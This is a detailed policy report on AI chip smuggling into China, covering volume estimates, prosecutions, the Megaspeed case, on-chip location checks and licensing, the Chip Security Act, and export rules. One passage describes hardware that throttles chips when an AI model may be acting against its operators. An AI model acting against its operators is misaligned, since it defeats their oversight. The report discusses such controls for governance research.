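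By 2024, reporters were finding a larger trade. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) collects their findings. The Wall Street Journal counted more than 70 distributors and spoke to 25 of them. The New York Times found nearly 100 shops that claimed to sell restricted chips, and one vendor described a single order of 2,000. The Information traced a $120 million order for 2,400 H100s that a Chinese company placed through a Malaysian shell company. In 2025, the Financial Times reported that more than $1 billion in Nvidia chips had entered China between April and July, just after the US restricted the H20.

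Sellers have reasons to exaggerate their stock, but reporters also saw contracts and photographs, and several outlets found the trade independently. Grunewald and Fist (2025), in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, searched three Chinese websites and found 57 listings for restricted servers and 75 for individual cards. Where sellers gave their stock, it averaged about 1,200 chips for servers and 400 for cards. Applying those averages to all the listings gives:

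57 × 1,200 + 75 × 400 = 98,400 chips

Some of the listings were probably fake, and two sellers may have advertised the same stock. But large buyers would rarely shop on a public forum, so the listings probably leave out some large sales. They are good evidence that a market existed, but not of its size.

Official records are more reliable but cover much less. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks, found that Chinese universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. Most of the buyers had ties to the government and the defense industry, so the purchases are directly relevant to BIS's military concerns. C4ADS also identified 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China.

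Customs data suggest far more smuggling. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion in server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion in exports to China. Smuggling would explain the $3.2 billion difference, since smugglers have to hide the destination from Malaysian officials but not from Chinese ones. But trade statistics often disagree for innocent reasons, such as goods passing through a third port. Customs categories for servers also include machines without restricted chips.

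### Convictions and charges

The clearest proof of smuggling comes from guilty pleas. In December 2025, the US Department of Justice announced in *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* that Alan Hao Hsu and his Houston company, Hao Global, had pleaded guilty that October. They admitted exporting or trying to export at least $160 million in H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025, with the help of more than $50 million from China. Hsu faced up to ten years in prison. Prosecutors also charged two other men in the same investigation, but those charges were only allegations.

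In June 2026, a federal court in California sentenced a Chinese national to a year and a day in prison for conspiring to export AI chips to China (Clough, 2026, *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme*).

Most of the money is in cases known from charges rather than convictions:

| Charges announced | Accused | Allegation |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, Singapore | Three men | Lied about the destination of servers worth $390 million |
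| August 2025, United States | Two people who ran ALX Solutions, California | Sent H100s and RTX 4090s to China through Singapore and Malaysia |
| November 2025, United States | Four people linked to Janford Realtor, Florida | Sent chips through Malaysia and Thailand and received $3.9 million from China |
| March 2026, United States | Three people linked to Supermicro | Arranged $2.5 billion in server purchases and diverted at least $510 million of them |
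| October 2026, United States | Owner of Earthmade Computer, California | Sent more than $300 million in servers through Malaysia and Singapore |

Singapore charged the three men with fraud rather than with breaking US export rules. The Transformer article *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* mentions reports that the chips were going to DeepSeek, but the charges do not depend on who received them.

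Technology Magazine's *Arrests Made as Millions of Nvidia Chips Smuggled into China* describes the ALX case as covering three years of shipments. In the Florida case, the US Department of Justice alleged that the defendants had used a company with a real-estate name as a front since September 2023. The $3.9 million figure comes from MLex's *US charges US, Chinese citizens in AI chip scheme* (2025).

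The Supermicro case is much larger. Supermicro, a Californian company, builds servers around Nvidia's chips. Prosecutors accused its co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw, along with a manager in its Taiwan office and an outside broker, of working with a Southeast Asian company that posed as the final user. The US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* lists three conspiracy charges, the most serious carrying up to 20 years in prison. According to the indictment, the Southeast Asian company's purchases in 2024 and 2025 totaled $2.5 billion. The indictment gives a figure for diversion only for a few weeks in April and May 2025, when at least $510 million in servers allegedly went to China.

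Prosecutors did not charge Supermicro itself. eWeek's *Super Micro Execs Charged in $2.5B Scheme to Ship Nvidia AI Servers* reports that the company put the two employees on leave, cut ties with the broker and said the alleged conduct broke its policies.

Later in March 2026, prosecutors charged three more people with conspiring to send servers to China through Thailand. Nvidia told CRN (*US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case*) that the buyers had failed its checks and received no chips from it. The case is therefore evidence of demand for smuggled chips, but it doesn't add to the number known to have reached China.

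The October 2026 indictment is more specific than most about the buyer. The Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026) reports that prosecutors say Earthmade's owner, Greg Lui, sold servers to the Chinese government. One order they cite was for 27 H100 servers at about $7.6 million. Enforcement has also spread beyond the United States. Tom's Hardware's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison* reports that Taiwan indicted nine people in September 2026 over exports of Nvidia's B300, a newer and faster chip than the H100. The OECD's *Malaysia Seizes $13M in Smuggled AI Chips at Kuala Lumpur Airport* (2026) reports that Malaysian customs officers seized 72 AI servers worth $13 million at the airport in June.

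### Estimating the total

Grunewald and Fist estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of about 140,000. Their model covers two routes. In one, resellers buy fairly small quantities through shell companies in third countries. In the other, a cloud company acting as a front buys directly from server makers and sends some of its stock to China. For each route, Grunewald and Fist chose a plausible range for every factor, such as the number of sellers and the chips each one sold, then drew values from these ranges many times to produce a distribution of totals.

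The result is so uncertain because the ranges for resellers, which Epoch AI later reused, are wide. They allow for 38 to 150 sellers in 2024, each handling between 204 and 12,000 chips. Multiplying the low ends gives fewer than 8,000 chips, and multiplying the high ends gives 1.8 million. Middle values of about 75 sellers and 1,560 chips each give roughly 117,000. Journalists' counts partly support the number of sellers, but the estimate of sales per seller is based on a handful of interviews.

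In Grunewald and Fist's median estimate, smuggled chips made up 10 percent of the training compute China acquired in 2024 (range 1 to 40 percent) and 6 percent of its capacity for running models (range 1 to 30 percent). The second share is probably lower because Nvidia legally shipped about a million H20s to China that year, and those chips are better suited to running models than to training them.

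Epoch AI published a larger estimate in April 2026. It measured chips in H100-equivalents, which count a newer chip such as the B200 as more than two H100s. It also converted two earlier estimates, including one by Aqib Zakaria of the newsletter ChinaTalk:

| Estimate | Period | Median in H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist | 2024 | 103,000 | 13,000 to 599,000 |
| Zakaria | Through 2025 | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
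| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

Epoch made two calculations and blended the results. The first estimates how many chips left legitimate supply chains (median 530,000), and the second estimates how many changed hands in China's grey market (median 700,000). The results overlap, which is somewhat reassuring. But Epoch took the main ranges for the second calculation from Grunewald and Fist, and Zakaria also started from their figure, so the three estimates in the table are not independent.

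Epoch's first calculation begins with a list of alleged cases that adds up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Nearly 90 percent of that total comes from two unproven cases, Supermicro (141,000) and Megaspeed (111,000), a Singapore cloud company that denies wrongdoing. Hao Global, whose guilty plea makes it the firmest case on the list, accounts for 1,776 chips, less than one percent of the total.

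Epoch reduced the alleged total to allow for false or exaggerated claims, and let Megaspeed's contribution fall as low as zero. It then scaled the result up to account for undiscovered cases, assuming that journalists and officials detect 10 to 80 percent of diverted chips, with a central estimate of about 25 percent. For example, if 150,000 H100-equivalents from the known cases reached China, the total would be 600,000 at a detection rate of 25 percent, 1.5 million at 10 percent and about 190,000 at 80 percent. Nobody has measured the detection rate for chips, so Epoch based its assumption partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud.

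Epoch says the true figure almost certainly exceeds 300,000. That seems too confident, because much of the evidence comes from two cases that no court has decided. A total in the hundreds of thousands is still more likely than not, since the customs gap and the reports of open sales in China also support it.

Smuggled chips supplied about a third of the AI compute inside China at the end of 2025, according to Epoch's median estimate. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China has access to 2.8 million H100-equivalents, including chips used remotely through the cloud. Epoch's 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents would be a little under a quarter of that larger total.

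Nvidia has long disputed the importance of this trade. Maruccia's *Federal authorities take down criminal network smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China* reports the company's argument that data centers are too complex to build from smuggled parts and that it does not support or repair restricted products. This is a good reason to think that smuggled chips are less useful than the same number bought legally, especially for training runs that need thousands of chips in one place. The argument is weaker if smugglers deliver complete servers by the hundred, as prosecutors allege in the Supermicro case.

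### Megaspeed and Nvidia's change of position

Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, in hardware worth at least $4.6 billion, between its founding in 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia had catalogued only about 86,000 chips at Megaspeed's sites. The difference of about 50,000 is a serious reason to suspect smuggling, but it does not show where the chips went. C4ADS traced a complicated set of owners who may have ties to China, but that does not prove smuggling either.

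Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has said he learned in 2024 that the US government was investigating Megaspeed. He told senators that servers often stayed in boxes for weeks or months before installation, and that Nvidia came to believe Megaspeed did not want it to look in all the boxes, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*. In June 2025 Nvidia's general counsel put Megaspeed on a no-sale list.

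In November 2025, five months after the no-sale decision, Huang still told Bloomberg that Nvidia had found "no diversion" of its chips to China. Senators confronted him with this statement when he testified under oath to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026. According to Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*, he answered that it was truthful because Nvidia's investigations at the time had not led it to believe Megaspeed was diverting chips.

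That may explain what he said about Megaspeed, but it doesn't explain his broader denial. By November 2025, Singapore had brought its fraud case, US prosecutors had charged the people behind ALX Solutions, and several newspapers had described the market in China. Hsu had also pleaded guilty, although the court documents were not yet public.

At the hearing, Huang changed his position. "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," he said, according to WKYU's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony*. He did not say how many. He also said that Nvidia had found no proof against Megaspeed and was still investigating. His admission is credible evidence of smuggling because Nvidia had a strong interest in denying it, but it does not support any particular estimate of the scale.

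Senators also asked about Jensen Huang's past personal relationship with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive who, US officials say, had contact with a Chinese intelligence agency. He said he did not believe she was a spy. The Justice Department is investigating Megaspeed and has sent subpoenas to Nvidia, though a person familiar with the matter said prosecutors do not regard Nvidia as a target.

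### After the sale

Huang told the committee that the chips had reached China through "our customers' customers' customer". Nvidia sells most of its chips to companies that build servers, which may then sell to distributors, resellers and cloud companies. Each seller deals mainly with the next buyer. Grunewald and Fist argue that sellers have little legal reason to investigate later buyers, because criminal penalties require a wilful violation and BIS has reportedly been reluctant to impose civil penalties without evidence of knowledge. Wilful avoidance of the facts counts as knowledge, but it is hard to prove against a company three sales away from the smuggler.

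False statements about the final user are also hard to tell from true ones. In the Supermicro case, prosecutors allege that after the real servers had left for China, the defendants showed non-working replicas to the company's auditors and prepared the replicas for a Commerce Department inspection. If the allegation is true, even a visit to the warehouse may not expose a false statement.

Some chips are first sold within the United States, so the purchase needs no export licence. A CBS News investigation found Chinese-owned companies in the United States that had bought advanced Nvidia chips, and some had then leased or sold them to companies in Southeast Asia, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026). Whether a later transfer needs a licence depends on the buyer and the destination.

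C4ADS recommends checking on buyers after the sale, and Grunewald and Fist want electronic verification of chips' locations, as the proposed Chip Security Act would require. KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026) reports that Huang told the senators Nvidia had just begun requiring customers to use software that tracks its chips. The October 2022 rule contained no such requirement. A licence under that rule governed a sale, so an H100 that arrived lawfully in Kuala Lumpur could be in Shenzhen a year later without any change in BIS's records.

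## Controls built into chips

Engineers could build into chips some of the oversight that export licences lack. In its October 2023 revision, BIS asked for technical solutions that would stop large numbers of controlled chips from being used together to train AI models of concern. The request was about the size of training runs rather than smuggling.

Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND responded in 2024 with a paper on hardware that might exempt chips from the 3A090 and 4A090 controls. Ansari describes two of its designs. In the "fixed set" design, a chip exchanges data at full speed only with a group of chips approved in advance. In the "offline licensing" design, a chip slows to 1 percent of its normal speed when its licence expires, so a day's work would take more than three months. With such designs, BIS could have allowed sales of fast chips that were useless for the purpose it feared.

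### Five designs

Ansari's April 2026 survey sorted 20 hardware mechanisms into four grades of readiness. "Currently deployable" means that working systems or prototypes exist, and "near-term" that engineers could finish the job without fundamental research. Designs that "require R&D" are plausible but have no working prototype, and "speculative" ones are only concepts. The grades come from published descriptions rather than new tests. These are the ones for the designs that matter most here:

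| Design | What it can prove or enforce | Hardware needed | Ansari's grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay-based location check | The chip is within a certain distance of a server | Keys already in the H100, new firmware, trusted servers | Near-term |
| Renewable licence | Someone in authority has recently approved the chip's use | New circuits that can block the chip's work | Requires R&D |
| Limit on links | The chip cannot join a large, fast cluster | New networking controls on the chip | Speculative |
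| Workload reporting | How many operations the chip performed, or which program it ran | Existing counters for a cooperative owner, protected ones otherwise | Requires R&D |
| Flexible guarantee | The chip followed a set of rules that can change after sale | A second processor in a tamper-proof enclosure | Requires R&D |

CNAS estimated in January 2024 that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip mechanisms fully. Getting enough of the new chips into use would then take another four years. On that estimate, work that began in 2024 would give governments broad coverage between mid-2029 and 2032.

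### Finding a chip by delay

Satellite positioning works poorly for locating chips because the signals don't penetrate data-center walls and are easy to fake. A delay-based check uses the network instead. A trusted server at a known address sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key that the manufacturer built in, then sends the result back. The server checks the signature to identify the chip and measures how long the exchange took.

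Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal can have spent at most 5 in each direction:

maximum distance = 10 ms × 200 km per ms ÷ 2 = 1,000 km

The chip may be much closer, because cable detours, router queues and the time the chip takes to sign all lengthen the exchange. A chip 300 km away on a busy network might also take 10 milliseconds, and it would still be correct to conclude that it is within 1,000 km. An owner can deliberately delay the reply, but that only enlarges the circle in which the chip could be. The owner cannot prepare the reply in advance because the random number is new each time.

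Suppose a chip sold to a company in Kuala Lumpur is now in Shenzhen, about 2,500 km away. A signal sent over fibre from a server in Kuala Lumpur would take at least 25 milliseconds to reach the chip and return. A smuggler with a perfect radio link could cut this to about 17, because radio signals travel through air at about 300 km per millisecond. A careful inspector would therefore assume the higher speed. At that speed, a 10-millisecond reply proves only that the chip is within 1,500 km of the server, which still rules out Shenzhen.

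The check works less well near a border. Hanoi is roughly 140 km from China, so a server there would need a reply within 1.4 milliseconds, even at fibre speed, to show that the chip had not crossed the border. Servers therefore have to be close to the data centers they check. Using several servers in different places can narrow down the chip's location, since the chip must be inside the circle around each server.

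Brass and Aarne, cited by Ansari, estimate the cost at less than $1 million over several years, using several dozen servers. An estimate from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), reported by Transformer, is higher, at $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for 100 to 500 servers costing about $25,000 each annually. Even $12.5 million is less than the price of 50 H100 servers in the Earthmade order.

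The delay shows where the key is, but not necessarily where the chip is. If someone extracted the key from a chip and copied it to an ordinary computer in Kuala Lumpur, that computer could respond to the check while the chip was being used in Shenzhen. The check also works only if the chip is switched on and connected. A chip still in its box in Malaysia would not respond, and neither would a smuggled chip that its new owner keeps offline, so an inspector would have to treat a long period without a response as a reason to visit.

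### Licences, links and meters

James Petrie, a specialist in compute security at the Future of Life Institute, has published the most detailed design for a renewable licence. It places thousands of small security blocks across the chip, each controlling a piece of circuitry the chip needs. Each block has a usage allowance that falls as the chip works. To renew it, the block generates a random number, and the licensing authority returns a signed licence for that number. An owner cannot reuse an old licence because the number will have changed. If the allowance runs out, the block disables its circuitry and the chip produces errors.

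Each block takes about 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would use 400 million, or half a percent of the H100's 80 billion, so space on the chip is not the obstacle. But the blocks have to be part of the original design, so nobody could add them to chips already sold. A smuggled chip with a 90-day allowance would stop within 90 days of continuous work unless its new owner could get a renewal. The authority could not tell from the licence where the chip is, so it would still need a location check or an inspection to decide whether to renew.

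Limits on the links between chips would apply from the moment of sale. One proposal, which Ansari traces to the BIS request, would keep data exchange outside an approved group of chips, or "pod", below 1 gigabyte per second. Sending the 800 gigabytes of a 400-billion-parameter model once would then take more than 13 minutes, compared with 16 seconds at 50 gigabytes per second. A pod of 256 H100s would need about 31 years at 40 percent utilization to perform 10^26 operations.

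Developers could respond by training on distant groups of chips that work mostly independently and rarely exchange results. Such methods have already produced models of up to 10 billion parameters over ordinary internet connections. Those models are small by current standards, but the methods are improving. Nobody has published a calculation of which speed limit would prevent frontier training while leaving scientific computing alone. Ansari therefore has two reasons to doubt this design, since the hardware doesn't exist and might be obsolete by the time it's built.

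Workload reporting would supply the total number of operations in a training run, which frontier AI laws depend on. An H100 already counts its operations, memory accesses and data traffic. But engineers added these counters to find faults, and an owner can access them through the chip's firmware. An honest company could use them to document its compliance with a law like California's, but they would not be adequate for detecting a company that was trying to hide a run.

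Chips can also produce signed statements about the software they run. The H100 has a trusted execution environment, an area that protects code and data even from the machine's owner. In principle, a developer could use this environment to prove it had run a particular safety test without showing anyone the model. Ansari wrote that such environments on AI chips did not yet work across many chips, which rules out proving anything about a whole frontier training run. Researchers have repeatedly broken Intel's older version for ordinary processors.

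Petrie and colleagues combine several of these functions in a design called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG. A separate "guarantee processor" monitors every instruction and all data going in or out of the AI chip. It could count operations, record fingerprints of the training data, or enforce a licence. It could also help prove that a developer had not done something, by accounting for all the chip's working time. If somebody opened its enclosure, the device would erase its secrets or permanently disable the chip.

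This design would let governments agree on new rules without replacing the hardware. But all the chip's traffic has to pass through the second processor, and nobody has published an estimate of how much this would slow the chip. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but they expect that strong physical security could take several years to develop and that early versions would have to settle for weaker security.

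### What engineers have tried

Location checks have come closest to practical use. Transformer reports a successful demonstration on H100s that used servers on Google's ordinary cloud service. This shows that an existing chip can respond to a location check and that governments may not need a special network of servers. It is much weaker evidence that the checks would work against an owner who wants to cheat and has money and physical access to the chip.

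A more recent paper, *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma and Forzani, 2026), proposes slowing the chip down by degrees when an AI model might be acting against its operators' wishes but nobody is certain. A complete shutdown would also stop harmless work on the same machine, so the design restricts the chip's memory system instead, mainly the cache, a small store of fast memory that the processing units share.

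In tests of common language-model calculations on a simulated A100, reducing the cache to an eighth of its size cut the speed of reading a prompt by up to 80 percent and hardly affected the speed of writing an answer. Making the cache eight times slower to respond mainly slowed writing instead. An operator could therefore choose which kind of work to slow. The added circuits are tiny, at most about 10,000 one-bit storage elements, and performance settled at its new level within 80,000 clock cycles, less than a tenth of a millisecond on an A100.

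Simulation is a normal way to test a chip design before building it, but it leaves out the hardest part. Ma and Forzani assume that neither the AI nor a human attacker can alter the circuits, and they leave the decision about when to slow the chip to another system. Cutting a chip's speed by 80 percent also leaves it with a fifth of its speed, so someone with five times as many chips could make up much of the loss.

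Nvidia has gone furthest in deployment, using software rather than new circuits. In December 2025 it introduced Fleet Intelligence, which customers use to monitor their chips across data centers. According to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026), the company confirmed that the software could show which country a chip was in, but did not say whether it would help against smuggling. When asked again in early October 2026, Nvidia replied that the diversion found so far was insignificant compared with the computing power China already had.

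On 30 November 2026, three days before Huang's testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, Nvidia announced that it would require its "neocloud" customers outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. Neoclouds are newer companies that specialize in renting out AI chips. The reporter Maggie Eastland writes that the software can track the location of processors for US government audits. The requirement covers companies like Megaspeed, and Nvidia could impose it without waiting for a new generation of hardware. But enforcement depends on Nvidia's willingness to cut off customers who don't comply, and the requirement doesn't seem to affect distributors or universities outside the neocloud business.

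### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the U.S. Congress' *Chip Security Act* (2025) on 8 May 2025, and eight House members from both parties introduced a House version a week later. Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025) presents the House bill as a response to reports of controlled chips entering China. The original House text would have given the Commerce Department 180 days after enactment to require that covered chips have mechanisms that "implement location verification" (U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025)).

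In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan also called on the government to explore location verification. The same month, the Semiconductor Industry Association and other trade groups asked the House Foreign Affairs Committee to study feasibility before legislating. Supporters began to offer the industry incentives. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), dated 15 July, suggested that the mechanisms could allow more flexible export controls and larger shipments to partner countries. This resembles RAND's idea of exempting chips with the right features.

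The Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 26 March 2026, a week after prosecutors announced the Supermicro charges. Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act* gives the vote as 42 to 0. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports a voice vote, but neither mentions any opposition. The Semiconductor Industry Association did oppose the bill that month, calling its requirements untested and potentially unworkable.

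By then, accounts of what the bill required had begun to differ. John Moolenaar, chairman of the House select committee on China, described it as "implementing location verification" in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026). Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* likewise reported that the bill would mandate location verification. In November, The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* still reported that chipmakers would have to track their processors' location. In *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), however, the Congressional Budget Office interprets the version the committee passed as covering mechanisms "potentially including on-site audits, legal attestations, or location trackers".

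The later text supports the Congressional Budget Office. Representative Bill Huizenga, the House sponsor, submitted it on 28 June as *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). It requires a mechanism that can reliably show whether a chip has gone illegally to a "destination of concern", meaning a country under a US arms embargo or another that the Commerce Department adds. Any of these would qualify:

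- Regular audits or inventories at the buyer's approved site.
- Regular statements that all the chips are accounted for, from an American company that controls them or another organization the department considers reliable.
- A delay-based check with a trusted server, using software or firmware.
- Another method that the department finds convincing.

The law would therefore allow location verification as one way to comply, without requiring it. The department could still require it for particular regions or companies, because the text lets requirements vary with the risk of diversion. For example, it might require electronic checks from a new cloud company in Malaysia but accept an annual inventory from Microsoft in Germany.

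Huizenga's text would give the department 210 days to report on the options, 270 to propose rules and a year to make them final. It would not direct the department to require kill switches, physical changes to the hardware for location checks, or features that disable a chip outside a permitted area, but it would not clearly forbid the department to go further under its other powers. The department could also require stronger mechanisms after later studies.

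The text would let the Commerce Department keep a record of exported AI chips, including each chip's location and current user, and demand this information from anyone who designs, sells or moves them. This provision has had little attention, but it may be the text's most important one for compute governance. Sastry and colleagues had proposed an international registry of this kind. The Congressional Budget Office expected the whole program to need the equivalent of ten more employees, at a cost of $12 million through 2031, which suggests that companies would do most of the checking.

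By November 2026 the Senate had added the bill to its version of the annual defense bill, along with the AI Overwatch Act and a measure on chipmaking equipment, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Unnamed people told Eastland that on 3 December the last committee chairman whose consent was needed agreed to keep all three in the final package, which Congress still had to pass. They also said that the bills had changed little. Eastland describes the chip requirement as "location tracking or inventory monitoring", which matches the June text.

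### Objections

Industry's argument that tracking may be unworkable is now much weaker. Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had said privately, but never in writing, that they could comply. Nvidia has not confirmed this. Nvidia's decision to require Fleet Intelligence is better evidence, because it shows that the company can already track at least some customers' chips. Critics of the original 180-day deadline noted that a major change to a chip's design takes two or three years, but the bill's current text allows a year and relies on techniques that already exist.

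The location check gives attackers little new to exploit, since it uses a key already in the chip and doesn't need access to the customer's data. A system that can switch chips off is much more dangerous. Someone who stole the licensing authority's signing key could approve smuggled chips, and an attacker who blocked license renewals could shut down a hospital's computers. Trusted execution environments have been broken before, which is a good reason to start with functions that can only report.

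Tampering is a harder problem because a smuggler can keep a chip for years. Ansari distinguishes commercial smugglers from governments and argues that designers should try to make tampering evident rather than impossible, as nuclear inspectors do with their seals. This seems realistic against resellers. If each chip has its own key, a reseller with 2,000 chips would have to extract 2,000 keys, unless it found a flaw in the firmware the chips share. A government laboratory could afford to look for such a flaw.

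The bill's alternatives also have weaknesses. Replicas like those alleged in the Supermicro case might fool an auditor, but they lack the key needed to answer a location check. Infobae reports that signal-based checks are the hardest of the bill's options to evade, and that CSET found in September 2026 that they were also the cheapest. Letting companies choose audits instead may therefore catch less smuggling at a higher cost. Combining the two would help most, because an audit can find chips still in their boxes and a location check can expose fakes.

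Foreign buyers may not want chips that report to the United States. In July 2025 Chinese authorities questioned Nvidia about the security of its chips. The company replied that they contained no kill switches or backdoors and that both would be bad ideas. Transformer is right that a delay-based check requires neither, but the suspicion is understandable because American researchers have published detailed designs for off-switches. Four of the eight treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include off-switches.

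Foster's plans give Beijing another reason for concern, because he intends to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require licences to operate advanced processors. Each processor would verify its licence before connecting. Brass and Aarne have described a similar feature that would disable a chip if nobody could confirm its location. Ansari thinks the main objection to disabling chips remotely is political, since few governments would let another country have the power to shut down their data centers. Some researchers suggest that several governments should have to agree before anyone disables a chip, but they have not worked out how this would be done.

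When Transformer examined the bill in 2025, most customers outside China had few alternatives to American chips, even if they distrusted tracking, because Chinese suppliers such as Huawei were still far behind in quality and volume. American companies' advantage may not last. Huizenga's text orders a yearly assessment of foreign competitors and allows the department to waive the requirements if they put American companies at an undue disadvantage. Allowing larger shipments to countries that accept the checks would probably do more to keep customers than a waiver, since buyers would get something in return for the loss of privacy.

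### What smuggling contributed

Most of these ideas began for reasons other than stopping chip smuggling. In 2000, officials discussed tagging exported computers and monitoring them remotely. Shavit's fingerprinting proposal and the BIS request, both from 2023, were about large training runs. *Secure, Governable Chips*, a January 2024 CNAS report by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers, already had wider aims than catching smugglers. Ma and Forzani's design is unrelated to smuggling. They criticize export controls for assuming that the danger comes from people who should not have the chip, when it might come from the AI running on it.

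One of the ideas gained political support because of smuggling. Reports of diversion prompted the House bill, and Bloomberg Government wrote that the Supermicro indictment gave it "new urgency". In November 2026 the Megaspeed investigation and Huang's brief resignation drew attention to it again, and Foster said the scandal had won over more of his colleagues. Lawmakers could agree that a chip sold to Malaysia should stay there even if they disagreed about whether governments should limit AI training.

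That support also determined which mechanism advanced. Congress took up location checks, the design best suited to detecting smuggling, and set aside operation counters and limits on links between chips, which would do more to verify how developers train their models. Huizenga's text takes much of the rest from the export controls, defining the covered chips by 3A090, 4A090 and related classifications and punishing violations under the Export Control Reform Act. It does not apply to chips in the United States, so the registry it permits would leave out the data centers where American companies train most of their frontier models.

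## From the end of the Diffusion Rule to the remote-access rule, 2025 to 2026

While Congress considered location checks, the second Trump administration changed who could buy American AI chips and on what terms. It abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule's worldwide limits in May 2025 and later reopened part of the Chinese market. In November 2026 it restricted how much computing power foreign data centers could rent to Chinese companies.

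### Dropping the worldwide limits

Shortly before companies had to comply with the Diffusion Rule, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it. According to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, BIS kept the older controls, which required a licence to export advanced chips to China, most of the Middle East, and any company with a Chinese parent company, wherever it was located. BIS did not say what would replace the rule.

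BIS also published guidance that month warning that using Chinese-designed AI chips, such as Huawei's Ascend, "risks violating" US export rules. It told suppliers that a data center's plan to train AI models for a company headquartered in China was a red flag, because the models might serve weapons programs or military intelligence. BIS could add a foreign company that did such training to the Entity List. But it did not prohibit ordinary rentals, so a Chinese developer could still rent chips in Malaysia that it was not allowed to buy.

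President Trump toured the Gulf the same week and announced agreements that replaced fixed national limits with negotiated ones. In Abu Dhabi he presented plans for a five-gigawatt AI campus that the Emirati company G42 would build. Reuters reported a preliminary agreement to let the United Arab Emirates (UAE) import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year. The Diffusion Rule's national limit would have allowed the country about 50,000 H100s over three years.

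Approvals came more slowly than the announcements suggested. In November 2025, the Commerce Department authorized G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed company, to each buy up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, provided they met security and reporting requirements. In July 2026, the department loosened its controls on the UAE further. According to *Commerce loosens export curbs on UAE, teeing up more high-tech sales* (Hawkins, 2026), the Emirati government would be able to get a wide range of sensitive technology, including AI chips, without a licence.

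### Payments for sales to China

The administration had at first tightened the controls on China. In April 2025 it told Nvidia that the H20, a slower chip the company had designed to fit the 2023 limits, now needed a licence. It reversed this decision in July, and Nvidia said officials had assured it that licences would be granted. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the reversal to a trade deal over Chinese exports of rare-earth magnets. In August, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15 percent of their revenue from the licensed chips they sold in China.

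In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, an H100 with larger and faster memory, with the US government this time taking 25 percent of the sales revenue. The H200's total processing performance (TPP) is almost seven times that of the H20.

Both payments raised legal doubts. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 forbids fees for considering a licence application. For the H200, the administration found another way to collect the money. On 14 January 2026 Trump imposed a 25 percent tariff on imports of certain advanced chips, exempting those staying in American data centers. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so the government could tax the chips when they entered the United States on their way to China. BIS's new licensing rule, which took effect on 15 January, ensured that they would pass through the United States.

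### The rule of 15 January 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) kept the licence requirement but replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for certain chips. A chip qualifies if its TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200, with a TPP of about 15,800 and a bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second, is well within both limits. AMD's MI325X, with a TPP of 20,919 and a bandwidth of about 6,000 gigabytes per second, only just qualifies, while Nvidia's newer B200 exceeds both limits.

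BIS had left memory speed out of the 2023 limits. Including it in 2026 brought the test closer to what matters for running models and for reinforcement learning. But the new limits were far looser, with a TPP limit of 21,000, more than four times the 4,800 that had put a chip in the upper tier since 2023.

An exporter has to meet a long list of conditions, of which these are the main ones:

- Sales to China must not delay any order from an American customer or use factory capacity needed for chips going to the United States.
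- Total shipments of the product to China and Macau may not exceed 50 percent of the amount shipped to users in the United States since it went on sale.
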